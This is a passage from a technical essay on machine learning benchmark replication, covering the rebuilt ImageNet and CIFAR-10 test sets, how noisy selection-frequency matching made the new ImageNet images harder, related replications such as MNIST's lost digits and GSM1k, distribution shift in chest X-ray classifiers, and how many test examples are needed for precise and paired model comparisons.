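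On the converted scale, the line between the best and worst CIFAR-10 models has a slope of about 1.04, and the ImageNet line from AlexNet to PNASNet-large has a slope of about 0.94. The ImageNet evidence against diminishing returns is therefore weaker than it appears from the figure of 1.11. The ImageNet results still look nothing like a plateau, since PNASNet-large led AlexNet by 26 percentage points on the old images and 28 on the new ones.

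That leaves the distribution gap, and on CIFAR-10 the team looked for its cause in several ways:

- They judged about 8% of the original test images to be near-duplicates of training images, a looser count than Barz and Denzler's 3.3%. A model with 93% accuracy overall would still get 92.4% on the rest, so duplicates explain less than one point.
- Retuning one network's settings for the new images raised its accuracy only from 85.3% to 85.8%.
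- Adding half of the new images to the training data brought the same network to 85.1% and 85.4% on the other half in two trials, against 84.9% without them.
- A network trained to tell old images from new ones was right 53.1% of the time at best, barely better than guessing.
- Nine graduate students labelled the images in each set that the models found hardest. On average they did 0.8 points better on the new ones.

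The student experiment was small, but together these checks suggest that the new set was harder for the models in a way that is difficult to see. Recht and colleagues attributed this to small variations in how people chose the images. For ImageNet, later researchers traced much of the drop in accuracy to noise in the measured selection frequencies.

### Three versions of the ImageNet test set

Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from the same Flickr candidates to see how much the choice of images matters. The main set matched the selection frequencies of the original images, meaning the share of workers who accepted each image. The second contained images that at least 70% of workers had accepted, and the third contained the ten most accepted images in each class.

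| Version | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original validation set | 0.71 | – |
| Matched frequency | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Top images | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three versions of the new ImageNet test set have 10,000 images and went through the same check for wrong labels, but average accuracy is about 14 points higher on the easiest than on the hardest. That gap is as large as the accuracy range of the neural networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and two small networks designed to match it. A tester could get a high accuracy without any wrong labels by keeping the images that workers agreed on most.

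The size of the drop depends on how the new images are chosen, since models did slightly better on the version made up of the images annotators accepted most often than on the original test set. On each version, the relationship between models' original and new accuracy was still close to linear. Accuracy on ImageNet is therefore a fairly good guide to which of two classifiers is better, but a poor guide to how often either would be right on another set of photographs.

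### Other replications

Recht and colleagues wished that the makers of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had kept a second test set hidden for several years. If it had been a random half of the same data, researchers could have used it to distinguish overfitting from a change in the images. The makers of MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset, did something similar by accident. They built a test set of 60,000 digits in 1994 but released only 10,000, and the rest were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the other 50,000 from the government collection that MNIST came from. The LeNet-5 network had an error rate of 0.82% on the released digits and 0.81% on reconstructions of the same digits, so the reconstruction made almost no difference.

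| Classifier | Error on the released 10,000 | Error on the lost 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best model (three networks combined) | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every classifier's error rose slightly, mostly within the margin of error, and the ranking barely changed. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 swapped places, but they were too close to tell apart. Overfitting may not explain all of the rise, because the nearest-neighbour method's error also rose even though it has only one main setting to tune. Almost half of the released digits also came from just 48 writers with unusually clean handwriting.

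Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable ranking to pairing, which means that all the classifiers are tested on the same digits. Suppose one classifier gets 200 of 10,000 digits wrong and another gets 170 wrong. Their separate 95% intervals overlap. But if 40 digits were misread only by the first classifier and 10 only by the second, the difference of 30 is well above the roughly 12 needed for 95% confidence. By their calculation, the conclusion would still hold if this were one of up to 4,545 such comparisons on the same test set. The error rates themselves become unreliable much sooner. After 50 experiments, the first classifier's 2% already has a margin of error of half a percentage point.

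A similar study of language models gave less uniform results. Inspired by Recht and colleagues, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new school mathematics problems modelled on GSM8K. People wrote all the problems without help from a language model, after seeing three GSM8K examples and being given a target number of solution steps. The team then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers also matched those in GSM8K. Annotators trying to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier.

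Some models still lost up to 8 points. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. On ImageNet, by contrast, every neural network lost a similar amount. A harder test set lowers every model's score, but leaked questions raise the old scores of only the models trained on them. The models most likely to reproduce GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops, though the correlation was modest (0.36). Zhang and colleagues think that some developers may also have trained on similar problems or picked the version of a model that did best on the benchmark. When scores are inflated by such different amounts, a ranking on the old test set can be misleading. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse on the new problems.

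Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that rankings hold up when the new test is close to the old one:

- *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared public tasks with held-out ones. Scores differed by 2.7 points on average, and the two rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.87. This measure is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0.87 means that about 93% of pairs are in the same order.
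- *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded benchmark questions. Accuracy moved up and down, but the order of the models stayed largely the same.
- *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reviews work on newer image collections meant as alternatives to ImageNet, which found large drops with stable rankings. On one of them, ImageNot, researchers trained six well-known methods from scratch and saw gains similar to those the methods had brought on ImageNet.

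### When the ranking doesn't carry over

Model rankings carry over less reliably as the new test's content diverges from the old one's. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) ranked 29 language models on tests originally written in the target language, and again on translations of MMLU. The rankings agreed closely (τ = 0.89) for Skolprov, a Swedish benchmark whose content overlaps broadly with MMLU's. Agreement was only 0.51 for SwedishFacts, which tests knowledge about Sweden, so about a quarter of the model pairs changed order.

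Rankings can also reverse when models rely on a shortcut that works only in the old data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. Suppose 80 of 100 X-rays of collapsed lungs in a test set show a tube. A model that looks only for tubes finds 80 of them, and one that examines the lung finds 75. Among 100 patients whose collapsed lungs have not yet been diagnosed, the first finds none and the second still finds about 75.

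Models that do better on the original population usually also do better on a new one, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Many researchers have taken it as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, the research behind the Stanford article. They derive the conditions under which a new test set can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, and prove that the pattern should disappear under those conditions. Most of the popular benchmarks they checked do show the pattern, so they conclude that those benchmarks can't test whether a model avoids shortcuts. That is a good reason not to use them for this purpose, but it doesn't tell us how often a change of population reverses a ranking in practice.

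In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. The training images came from four collections, and the researchers also tested the models on 71,433 images from another hospital system. Across models, accuracy on the old images and accuracy on the new ones had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then used an optimization method to search for a subset of the new images on which this relationship reversed. They found one containing 55,000 images, 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60. On those images, models that were more accurate on the old data tended to be less accurate.

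A search for a negative correlation will tend to find one, so the size of the subset matters more than its existence. On PACS, a collection of photographs and drawings, the largest clearly reversed subset had only 250 of 3,929 images. The researchers also checked each subset on models that had not been used to choose it, and random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation. The negative correlation does seem to be real for chest X-rays, but a hospital would find it hard to act on because the patients' conditions in the subset differ only modestly from those in the whole set. For example, one group of lung-lining conditions appears in 68% of the subset and 61% of all the images.

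Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the relationship between accuracy on the original and new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used a version of MNIST in which a digit's colour partly predicted its label, and tested models on new digits where colour was less predictive. When models had memorized wrong training labels, those with higher accuracy on the original population did worse on the new digits. Without the wrong labels, or when training stopped before the models had memorized them, models with higher accuracy on the original population also did better on the new digits. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) found that changing the source of a test set's reference labels often changed which model ranked first on the same X-rays.

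A stable ranking may not be enough for a hospital. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested two X-ray classifiers on collections from three hospitals, and the same one did better on average at all three. It also remained good at ordering patients by their risk of fluid in the lungs. But its developers had used data from the first hospital to set the score above which it reports a finding. At one of the other hospitals, the share of cases of fluid in the lungs that it detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%.

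## How noisy matching made the rebuilt ImageNet test set harder

Recht and colleagues chose the images for their new ImageNet test set so that crowd workers accepted them about as often as the original ones, but models were about 12 points less accurate on the new set. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of that drop to the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the measured selection frequencies were noisy, and matching on them made the new images harder than the old ones.

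They explain the problem with two piles of coins. Every coin in pile A is rigged to land heads every time, while the coins in pile B are fair. A collector who wants coins from B that match those in A flips each coin ten times and keeps the B coins that land heads every time. A fair coin does this once in 1,024 attempts, so a pile of 10,240 fair coins supplies about ten. On those ten flips, the chosen coins look exactly like rigged coins, but if the collector flips them ten more times, they will land heads about half the time. No analysis of the first ten flips could have revealed this, because the collector used them to choose the coins.

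### Equal readings from unequal pools

An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would accept its label. Testers can't observe it, so they estimate it with the share of n workers who accept the label. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if many groups of n workers judged the same image.

The matching starts from a reading and treats it as the image's true value, but the likely true value for a given reading depends on where the image came from. ImageNet's makers had already filtered its images by vote. The Flickr candidates for the new test set were unfiltered search results, so more of them were doubtful.

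Suppose there are only two kinds of image, clear ones that 90% of workers accept and doubtful ones that 50% accept. Ten workers judge each image. Exactly seven of them accept a clear image 5.7% of the time and a doubtful one 11.7% of the time. Now take 10,000 images from each pool:

| Pool | Clear images | Clear images with seven votes | Doubtful images with seven votes | Average true frequency of images with seven votes |
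|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 9,000 | 517 | 117 | 83% |
| Flickr | 3,000 | 172 | 820 | 57% |

A tester who replaces a seven-vote ImageNet image with a seven-vote Flickr image has matched the readings perfectly, but the true frequency has dropped from 83% to 57% on average. I made these pools very different to make the effect easy to see. The general rule is Bayes' theorem:

p(s | reading) = p(s) × p(reading | s) / p(reading)

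Here s is the true frequency and p(s) is its distribution in the pool. The middle factor is the same for both pools, but p(s) differs.

The same reasoning applies to low readings on old images. Tsipras and colleagues point out that workers had already approved every ImageNet image once, so a low reading in a new experiment is more likely to be an underestimate than a sign of a bad image.

Engstrom and colleagues also considered whether bias came from the five bands into which Recht and colleagues sorted the readings. Within the band from 0 to 0.2, for example, the old images might cluster around 0.15 and the Flickr images around 0.1. The banding probably had little effect on average, because the new set's mean reading was no lower than the old set's.

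### How large the bias is in a simple model

Engstrom and colleagues also worked out the effect in a simplified model, where the true selection frequencies in each pool follow a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. The density of Beta(α, β) is proportional to s^(α−1) × (1 − s)^(β−1), and the mean is α/(α + β).

The Flickr candidates follow Beta(α, β), and the ImageNet images follow Beta(α + 1, β), whose density has one extra factor of s. This is the distribution ImageNet would have if its makers had shown each Flickr candidate to a single worker and kept those that the worker accepted. The new test set then arises in four steps:

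1. n workers judge each candidate, and k of them accept it. The testers keep the candidate with a probability proportional to p₁(k)/p_F(k), where p₁(k) is the share of ImageNet images with k votes and p_F(k) is the share of Flickr candidates with k votes. The images they keep then have the same distribution of votes as ImageNet.
2. For these beta distributions, the ratio simplifies to a constant times (k + α)/(n + α + β).
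3. A candidate with true frequency s gets ns votes on average, so its average chance of selection is proportional to (ns + α)/(n + α + β).
4. The density of the new set is the Flickr density times this chance. Multiplying the Flickr density by s gives the ImageNet density, apart from a constant, so the ns term contributes a share of ImageNet. The α term contributes a share of the unchanged Flickr pool.

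With the constants worked out, the result is

new set = n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Flickr

Noisy matching made the new test set a mixture of ImageNet and the unfiltered Flickr pool, not the copy of ImageNet's distribution that the testers wanted. With no workers, the new set would be the Flickr pool itself. As the number of workers n grows, the set approaches ImageNet's distribution but does not reach it for any finite n.

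For α = β = 2, the average true frequency is 50% on Flickr and 60% in ImageNet. The table shows what matching produces.

| Workers per image | Weight on the unfiltered pool | New set's average true frequency | New set's average reading in the data used for matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.4% | 55.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 28.6% | 57.1% | 60% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 59.1% | 60% |
| 400 | 1.0% | 59.9% | 60% |

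With 10 workers, more than a quarter of the new set behaves like unfiltered search results. Going from 10 to 40 workers cuts the shortfall in the average from 2.9 points to 0.9. The last column is always 60% because the procedure forces the readings to match, so checking the new set against those same readings will show a perfect match, as with the coins.

The values α = β = 2 are only an illustration. Engstrom and colleagues needed new judgements to measure the bias in the real test set.

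### Measuring the images again

Workers on Mechanical Turk judged all the images in the new test set and a subset of the original ones, with 40 workers per image. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures for one class, made up of ten original images, ten new ones, 22 Flickr candidates and six pictures from other classes to catch careless workers.

| Experiment | Original images | New images |
|---|---|---|
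| Recht and colleagues, about 10 workers per image | 71% | 73% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, 40 workers per image | 85.2% | 80.7% |

The new images went from two points ahead to 4.5 points behind. The model predicts this change when the second measurement doesn't reuse the judgements used to select the images.

Both averages also rose, probably because Engstrom and colleagues admitted only workers who had had at least 95% of their earlier tasks approved. They also paid about twice as much. They cite a study in which 33.9% of workers without that approval record failed a test of attention, against 2.6% of those with it. When asked whether they had ever had a fatal heart attack, 16.4% of the workers without the record said yes. Engstrom and colleagues also shuffled the order of the pictures and let no one judge the same image twice, which had happened in the earlier experiment.

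These changes shouldn't favour one set over the other, since the workers couldn't tell old images from new ones. But the two experiments do differ, so Engstrom and colleagues also looked for the bias in Recht and colleagues' own data. They ran three checks:

- **Fewer workers.** They weighted the Flickr candidates to match ImageNet's readings, using different numbers of workers. Models did 20.8 points worse on the unweighted candidates than on ImageNet. Matching with five workers per image cut the gap to 14.0 points, and matching with ten cut it to 12.2. The gap was still shrinking at ten, so more workers would probably have cut it further.
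- **Held-out workers.** They chose images using five workers' judgements and checked them using the rest. The chosen images had an average reading of 71% from the first group, the same as ImageNet, and 69% from the second.
- **A better starting pool.** They removed every candidate that fewer than two of four held-out workers had accepted, then repeated the matching with five other workers. The average reading was within 0.2 points of what they got from the full pool, but models scored about three points higher.

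I find the last check the most convincing. If matching had worked, the quality of the starting pool wouldn't have affected accuracy.

### Splitting the accuracy gap

A lower selection frequency matters only to the extent that it lowers accuracy. To measure this, Engstrom and colleagues split the drop into parts. Let A be a model's accuracy, S the original test set, S′ the new one and D′ the population that S′ came from. Let D* be the same population as D′, reweighted so that its true selection frequencies have the same distribution as ImageNet's. Then

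A_S − A_S′ = (A_S − A_D*) + (A_D* − A_D′) + (A_D′ − A_S′)

The first bracket is the bias-corrected gap, the part of the drop that selection frequency can't explain. The second is the selection gap, which exists only because the matching failed. The last is the sampling error of the new test set.

Suppose a model gets 85% of easy images and 50% of hard ones right, and scores 80% on ImageNet. If 40% of the new images are hard, it scores 71% on the new test set, a drop of nine points. If only 20% of ImageNet's images are hard, reweighting the new images to that mix raises the score to 78%. The seven points recovered are the selection gap, and the remaining two are the bias-corrected gap.

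Engstrom and colleagues say they leave out the sampling error because their confidence intervals are at most 0.1 points, which seems too small for 10,000 images. Recht and colleagues' intervals for the same test set extend about 0.9 points on either side, and testing more models on the same images doesn't shrink them. An error of that size is small compared with a drop of almost 12 points, but not compared with the few points that remain after the correction. The final estimate's margin of 1.5 points should cover most of it, because Engstrom and colleagues calculated their margins by resampling the images.

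The difficulty is in estimating A_D*. In theory it is

A_D* = ∫ g(s) × p₁(s) ds

where g(s) is the model's accuracy on new images with true frequency s, and p₁(s) is the distribution of true frequencies in ImageNet. Neither is observable, so Engstrom and colleagues estimated the result in three ways.

### Three estimates of the remaining gap

The naive estimator treats the readings as the true frequencies. For each number of votes from 0 to 40, it weights the model's accuracy on new images with that many votes by the share of ImageNet images with the same number. This raised accuracy on the new images by 6.0 points on average and left a gap of 5.7 points.

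But the naive estimator also matches on noisy readings, so it has a milder version of the same bias. Engstrom and colleagues confirmed this by using fewer of the 40 judgements. The gap was 8.5 points with five workers per image and 7.3 with ten. Every model's adjusted accuracy rose as the number of workers increased, so the 5.7-point gap is probably still too large.

The jackknife, a standard statistical method for reducing bias, estimates how much further the gap would fall with unlimited workers. It recalculates the estimate with each worker left out in turn and takes the average change. If θ is the naive estimate from n workers and θ₋ is the average estimate with one worker left out, then

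estimated bias = (n − 1) × (θ₋ − θ)

If the bias is c/n for some constant c, leaving out one worker changes it to c/(n − 1), an increase of c/(n(n − 1)). Multiplying that increase by n − 1 gives c/n, the original bias. The jackknife reduced the gap from 5.7 to 4.6 points. With 40 workers, a correction of 1.1 points means leaving out one worker widened the gap by only about 0.03 points on average, so the method depends on measuring very small changes accurately.

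The jackknife also assumes that the bias is close to c/n, which is only roughly true of the published figures. The gap fell by 1.2 points between five and ten workers. If the bias were exactly c/n, the gap would have fallen by another 0.9 points between 10 and 40 workers, but it fell by 1.6. Engstrom and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own plots and concluded that the jackknife probably corrects too little.

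The third method avoids treating readings as true values at all. It models the true frequencies and the noise separately, in three stages:

1. For each dataset, it assumes that the true frequencies follow a mixture of three beta distributions, and that each of the 40 workers accepts an image with a probability equal to its true frequency. It then finds the mixture that makes the observed votes most likely.
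2. It assumes that a model's accuracy changes smoothly with true frequency, and finds the smooth curve g(s) that best reproduces how often the model was right at each number of votes.
3. It puts the curve and ImageNet's estimated distribution into the integral for A_D*.

This gave a gap of 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The result depends on the assumed shapes, but it barely changed when Engstrom and colleagues used fewer than half the workers or more than four times as many parameters.

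| Method | Gap left (points) | Part of the drop explained (points) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 ± 1.0 | 0 | The original matching worked |
| Naive | 5.7 | 6.0 | 40 workers give the true frequency |
| Jackknife | 4.6 | 7.1 | The bias is close to c/n |
| Parametric model | 3.6 ± 1.5 | 8.1 | The fitted curves have the right shapes, and all workers are equally strict |

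The often-quoted estimate of the remaining gap, 3.6 percentage points, relies on the most assumptions. The naive estimate relies on the fewest, and its known error overstates that gap. So the claim that noisy matching caused at least half of the drop is better supported than the claim that it caused 70%.

Recht and colleagues' data can't give the exact figure, because the jackknife and the parametric model need more than ten workers per image. Engstrom and colleagues found that matching with ten workers recovered 8.6 points on the original data, about twice the 4.4 points it recovered on the new data. They take this as a sign that the full correction may exceed 8.1 points. But the original data started from unfiltered candidates, where models were 20.8 points behind, so there was more to recover. If the full correction were also twice as large, at 16.2 points, the remaining gap would be 4.6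 points. Engstrom and colleagues claim only that the original data make a gap of 3.6 points plausible.

### What happens to the argument about overfitting

Recht and colleagues had argued against adaptive overfitting because the line relating new ImageNet accuracy to old had a slope of 1.11, whereas overfitting would be expected to give a slope below 1. Engstrom and colleagues, using more than 100 models, found a slope of 1.13 ± 0.05 before their correction and 1.01 ± 0.09 after it.

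The correction removes much of the extra slope because it removes the extra difficulty, which lowers weak models' accuracy more than strong models'. In Recht and colleagues' normal-curve model, a classifier with 63% accuracy loses about 1.6 times as many percentage points as one with 85%.

The weakest and strongest models in the study are 22 points apart on the original images. They would be 25 points apart on the new ones with a slope of 1.13, and just under 23 with the corrected slope of 1.01. So progress on ImageNet still carries over almost one for one. But the corrected slope could be as low as 0.92, in which case the strongest model's score would be inflated by almost two points more than the weakest model's. The slope was evidence against overfitting before the correction, but now it isn't evidence either way.

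Recht and colleagues had admitted that the slope couldn't detect overfitting that inflates every score by the same amount. Before the correction, such inflation could in principle have accounted for nearly all of the 11.7-point drop. Afterwards, it can account for only about 3.6 points, unless the new images are easier in some way that selection frequency doesn't capture. The correction therefore makes overfitting large enough to render ImageNet scores meaningless less plausible, though it also makes a small amount harder to rule out.

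### What the correction leaves out

One of the limitations that Engstrom and colleagues list is that their noise model treats all workers as equally strict, although some tick more boxes than others whatever the picture. If an image happens to get several lenient judges, its measured selection frequency will be further off than the model allows, so the true bias is probably larger and the remaining gap smaller.

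Another is that workers' standards may have changed in the years between the two datasets. Suppose the earlier workers rejected toy cars as examples of "sports car" and the later ones accepted them. Only the new set would then contain toy cars. Today's workers would give both sets high readings, so no amount of matching on those readings would reveal the difference. More generally, every ImageNet image had to meet both the old and the new standards, but the new images had to meet only the new ones. Engstrom and colleagues would expect models to do better on ImageNet for that reason, and they see no good way to correct for it without knowing more about both experiments.

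Whatever remains after that is some combination of a real change in the pictures, adaptive overfitting and sampling error. These three can't be separated without fresh images from the population that ImageNet originally came from.

### Later studies of the same drop

I found no direct rebuttal of the calculation, but several later studies examine the same drop in other ways. The most important is *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), whose authors include all four makers of the new test set. Five of the paper's authors trained themselves to recognize ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then labelled 1,000 images from each test set. They counted an answer as correct if it matched any valid label for the image.

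| Labeller | Original images | New images | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Most accurate person | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

Each person's scores on the two sets differed by at most one point, while the models in the study scored five to eight points lower on the rebuilt set. Shankar and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to the change in the images is a real weakness of neural networks, since people cope with it easily.

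I think this can be true even though Engstrom and colleagues found that crowd workers accept the new images less often. The trained labellers spent a median of 26 seconds on each image and could consult 100 example pictures per class, while a crowd worker quickly scans a grid of 48 pictures. An image with an awkward angle or a half-hidden object might lose several crowd votes but still be easy for someone who looks at it for half a minute. The experiment with trained labellers shows that a good classifier could label the new images correctly, but not that the two sets contain the same mix of easy and hard images, which a fair replication needs.

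Images with several valid labels may explain another part of the drop. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, tested 315 models. Scored against the original single labels, the models lost 6 to 14 points on the new images. When any valid label counted as correct, they lost 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one. The researchers attribute this to the larger share of images with more than one valid label in the new set, about 48% compared with 16% in the old one.

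That 32-point difference is probably exaggerated, because the labels for the old images came from Beyer and colleagues' relabelling and those for the new images from Anzaku and colleagues' own earlier work. If the second project accepted labels more readily, more of the new images would have several labels, and models would more easily be counted right on them. Anzaku and colleagues also cite Shankar and colleagues, whose reviewers labelled both sets and found several labels in 30.0% of the old images and 34.4% of the new ones. A difference of about four points can't explain nearly as much of the drop in accuracy.

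Images with more than one valid label probably still explain part of the drop in accuracy. ResNet-50 lost 12.8 points in the original replication and 8.4 in Shankar and colleagues' sample, where any valid label counted. This effect may also be partly independent of selection frequency. Tsipras and colleagues note that workers readily accept the ImageNet label for a picture with several objects, because the labelled object is there, but the picture can still be hard for a model that has to guess which object the label refers to. We can't simply add the corrections for multiple labels and selection frequency, since some images are both crowded and unclear, and neither study measured the overlap.

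Two further suggestions are more tentative. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* describes an analysis that accounted for models' uncertainty about each prediction and also found a smaller drop than the original analysis did. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) conjectures that the date of the photographs matters. Everything in ImageNet dates from before 2012, while some of the new pictures are from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram grew from 50 million to 300 million users. If people began taking different kinds of pictures in those years, models trained on older ones would do worse. This could account for some of the drop that selection frequency doesn't explain, but nobody has shown how many points.

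### Matching any two datasets on a noisy measurement

The same problem can affect anyone who picks items from one pool to match items from another. Engstrom and colleagues note that researchers in ecology and causal inference had described similar effects long before. Statisticians call the underlying effect regression to the mean. An unusually high reading is probably due in part to luck, so the item's true value tends to lie closer to the average of its own pool. When the two pools have different averages, items with matching readings therefore tend to have different true values.

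For pools with bell-shaped distributions and the same spread, there is a simple formula for how much of the original difference survives:

difference left after matching = (1 − r) × difference between the pool averages

Here r is the reliability of the measurement, which is the share of the variation in readings that comes from real differences between items. In the beta model, the weight on the unfiltered pool corresponds to 1 − r.

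Suppose the hospital wants to compare its patients with those of a second hospital, and matches them on blood pressure. The average pressure is 150 at the first hospital and 130 at the second. True pressures have a standard deviation of 10 at each hospital, and the error in a single reading also has a standard deviation of 10. Then r = 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5. After matching on one reading, the first hospital's patients still have a true pressure 10 points higher on average, even though the recorded pressures are the same. If the hospitals instead match on the average of four readings per patient, the variance of the error falls from 100 to 25, r rises to 0.8 and the remaining difference is 4 points.

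The bias disappears if the measurement is exact or if the two pools already have the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues, for example, matched their new mathematics problems to GSM8K partly on the size of the answers, which has no measurement error. But if the builders of a benchmark choose new questions by a difficulty score estimated from a dozen models' answers, some questions will look hard only because those models happened to get them wrong, and a new group of models will do better on them.

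The remedy is to measure the chosen images again, using data that played no part in choosing them. Testers who can collect only ten judgements per image can use five to choose the images and the other five to check them. The choice will be noisier, but they will be able to see any mismatch. If they find one, they can reweight the images using the fresh judgements. They can also swap some images for others, but then they need another round of measurement, because the fresh judgements will have helped choose the new set. Testers can also reduce the problem by making the pools more alike before matching, as Engstrom and colleagues did by removing the candidates that few workers had accepted.

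Measuring again costs little compared with building a test set. One grid held all ten of a class's new images and ten old ones for comparison, so showing each image to 40 workers took 40,000 grids for the 1,000 classes. Engstrom and colleagues report paying 20 to 23 cents per grid, which makes the total $8,000 to $9,200 before Amazon's fees.

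## How large a test set must be

A team can use the standard error formula in reverse, by choosing the precision it wants and solving for the number of test examples. If a is the expected accuracy and the 95% interval should extend at most E on either side of the score, then

n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / E²

For an accuracy of 80% and an interval of ±1 percentage point, that is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0001, or about 6,100 examples.

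| Interval (points) | Accuracy near 50% | Accuracy near 80% | Accuracy near 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 | 380 | 250 | 70 |
| ±3 | 1,070 | 680 | 200 |
| ±1 | 9,600 | 6,100 | 1,800 |
| ±0.5 | 38,400 | 24,600 | 7,300 |

The 50% column is the worst case, so it is the safe choice for a team that can't guess its model's accuracy. The 70 in the last column is only a rough guide, because a model would make three or four errors on such a test and the formula is unreliable with so few.

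Halving the interval takes four times as many examples. The number of correct predictions then varies only twice as much from one test set to another, because lucky and unlucky examples partly cancel out. The score is that number divided by four times as many examples, so it varies half as much.

*DISCO* (Benkirane, Asenov and colleagues, 2026), a suite of tests for software that reads documents, uses 500 items from most of its source datasets to save money. The paper gives the resulting confidence interval as roughly ±4 points. It is ±4.4 at 50% accuracy, ±3.5 at 80% and ±2.6 at 90%. At 80%, halving the interval to ±1.75 would take another 1,500 items, and halving it again would take 6,000 more.

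These figures measure only sampling error. ResNet-50's ImageNet score, measured on 50,000 validation images, has an interval of about ±0.4 points, yet its score was 12.8 points lower on the rebuilt test set.

### Comparing two models

Suppose the hospital's team tests two classifiers, each on a different set of 1,000 records. Classifier A gets 900 right and classifier B gets 880 right. To find the standard error of the difference, the team squares the two standard errors (0.95 and 1.03 points), adds them and takes the square root, which gives 1.4 points. The measured gap is 2 points with a margin of ±2.7, so B could be the better classifier.

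Now suppose the team runs both classifiers on the same 1,000 records, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 850 | 50 |
| A wrong | 30 | 70 |

The 920 records on which both are right or both are wrong add nothing to the gap, so only the other 80 matter. If d is the share of records that only one classifier gets right and g is the gap, then

standard error of the gap = √( (d − g²) / n )

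The standard error here is √((0.08 − 0.0004)/1,000), or 0.89 points. The interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points, so A is probably better. The scores are the same as before, but the comparison no longer depends on whether one classifier happened to get easier records.

The team was a little lucky, though. If the true gap is 2 points, a test like this one would detect it only about 61% of the time. That chance is the test's statistical power, the probability of finding a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires a true gap of 2.8 standard errors. Of those, 1.96 are needed to reach significance and another 0.84 to get there four times out of five. The number of test examples is then

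n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

For the two classifiers, this gives about 1,560 records, compared with 3,840 for each classifier if they use separate test sets. The table shows how much the required size depends on how often the models differ.

| Examples that only one model gets right | To detect a 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 970 | 150 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 310 |
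| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 620 |
| 40% | 31,400 | 7,800 | 1,250 |

Benkirane and colleagues say that their 500 items are enough to detect gaps of 7 to 9 points between systems. That figure is right if each system has a separate test set. Their systems were tested on the same documents, so a paired test could detect a gap of about 4 points if two systems differed on 10% of the items.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives paired formulas for language models and recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, because detecting a three-point gap takes about 969. The example assumes that scores on individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Those assumptions give a variance of 1/12, not the 1/9 used in Miller's calculation, so about 730 questions would be enough. The example also assumes that testers can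 see the probability a model gives to the right answer. If each model instead answers once, right or wrong, the test needs about 3,600 questions. Asking every question ten times and averaging the scores would reduce that to about 1,000.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applied the paired calculation to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. In 11 of 40 comparisons between models of similar size on four benchmarks, the benchmark had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. These 11 included all seven gaps of 2 points or less and none of the gaps above 5 points. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the ranking were too small to detect with 80% power.

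This standard is stricter than statistical significance. One gap of 0.46 points on 10,042 questions was just significant by a common test, but the benchmark had only about half the questions the standard requires. A gap that fails the standard may still be real, but a second test of the same size could easily miss it.

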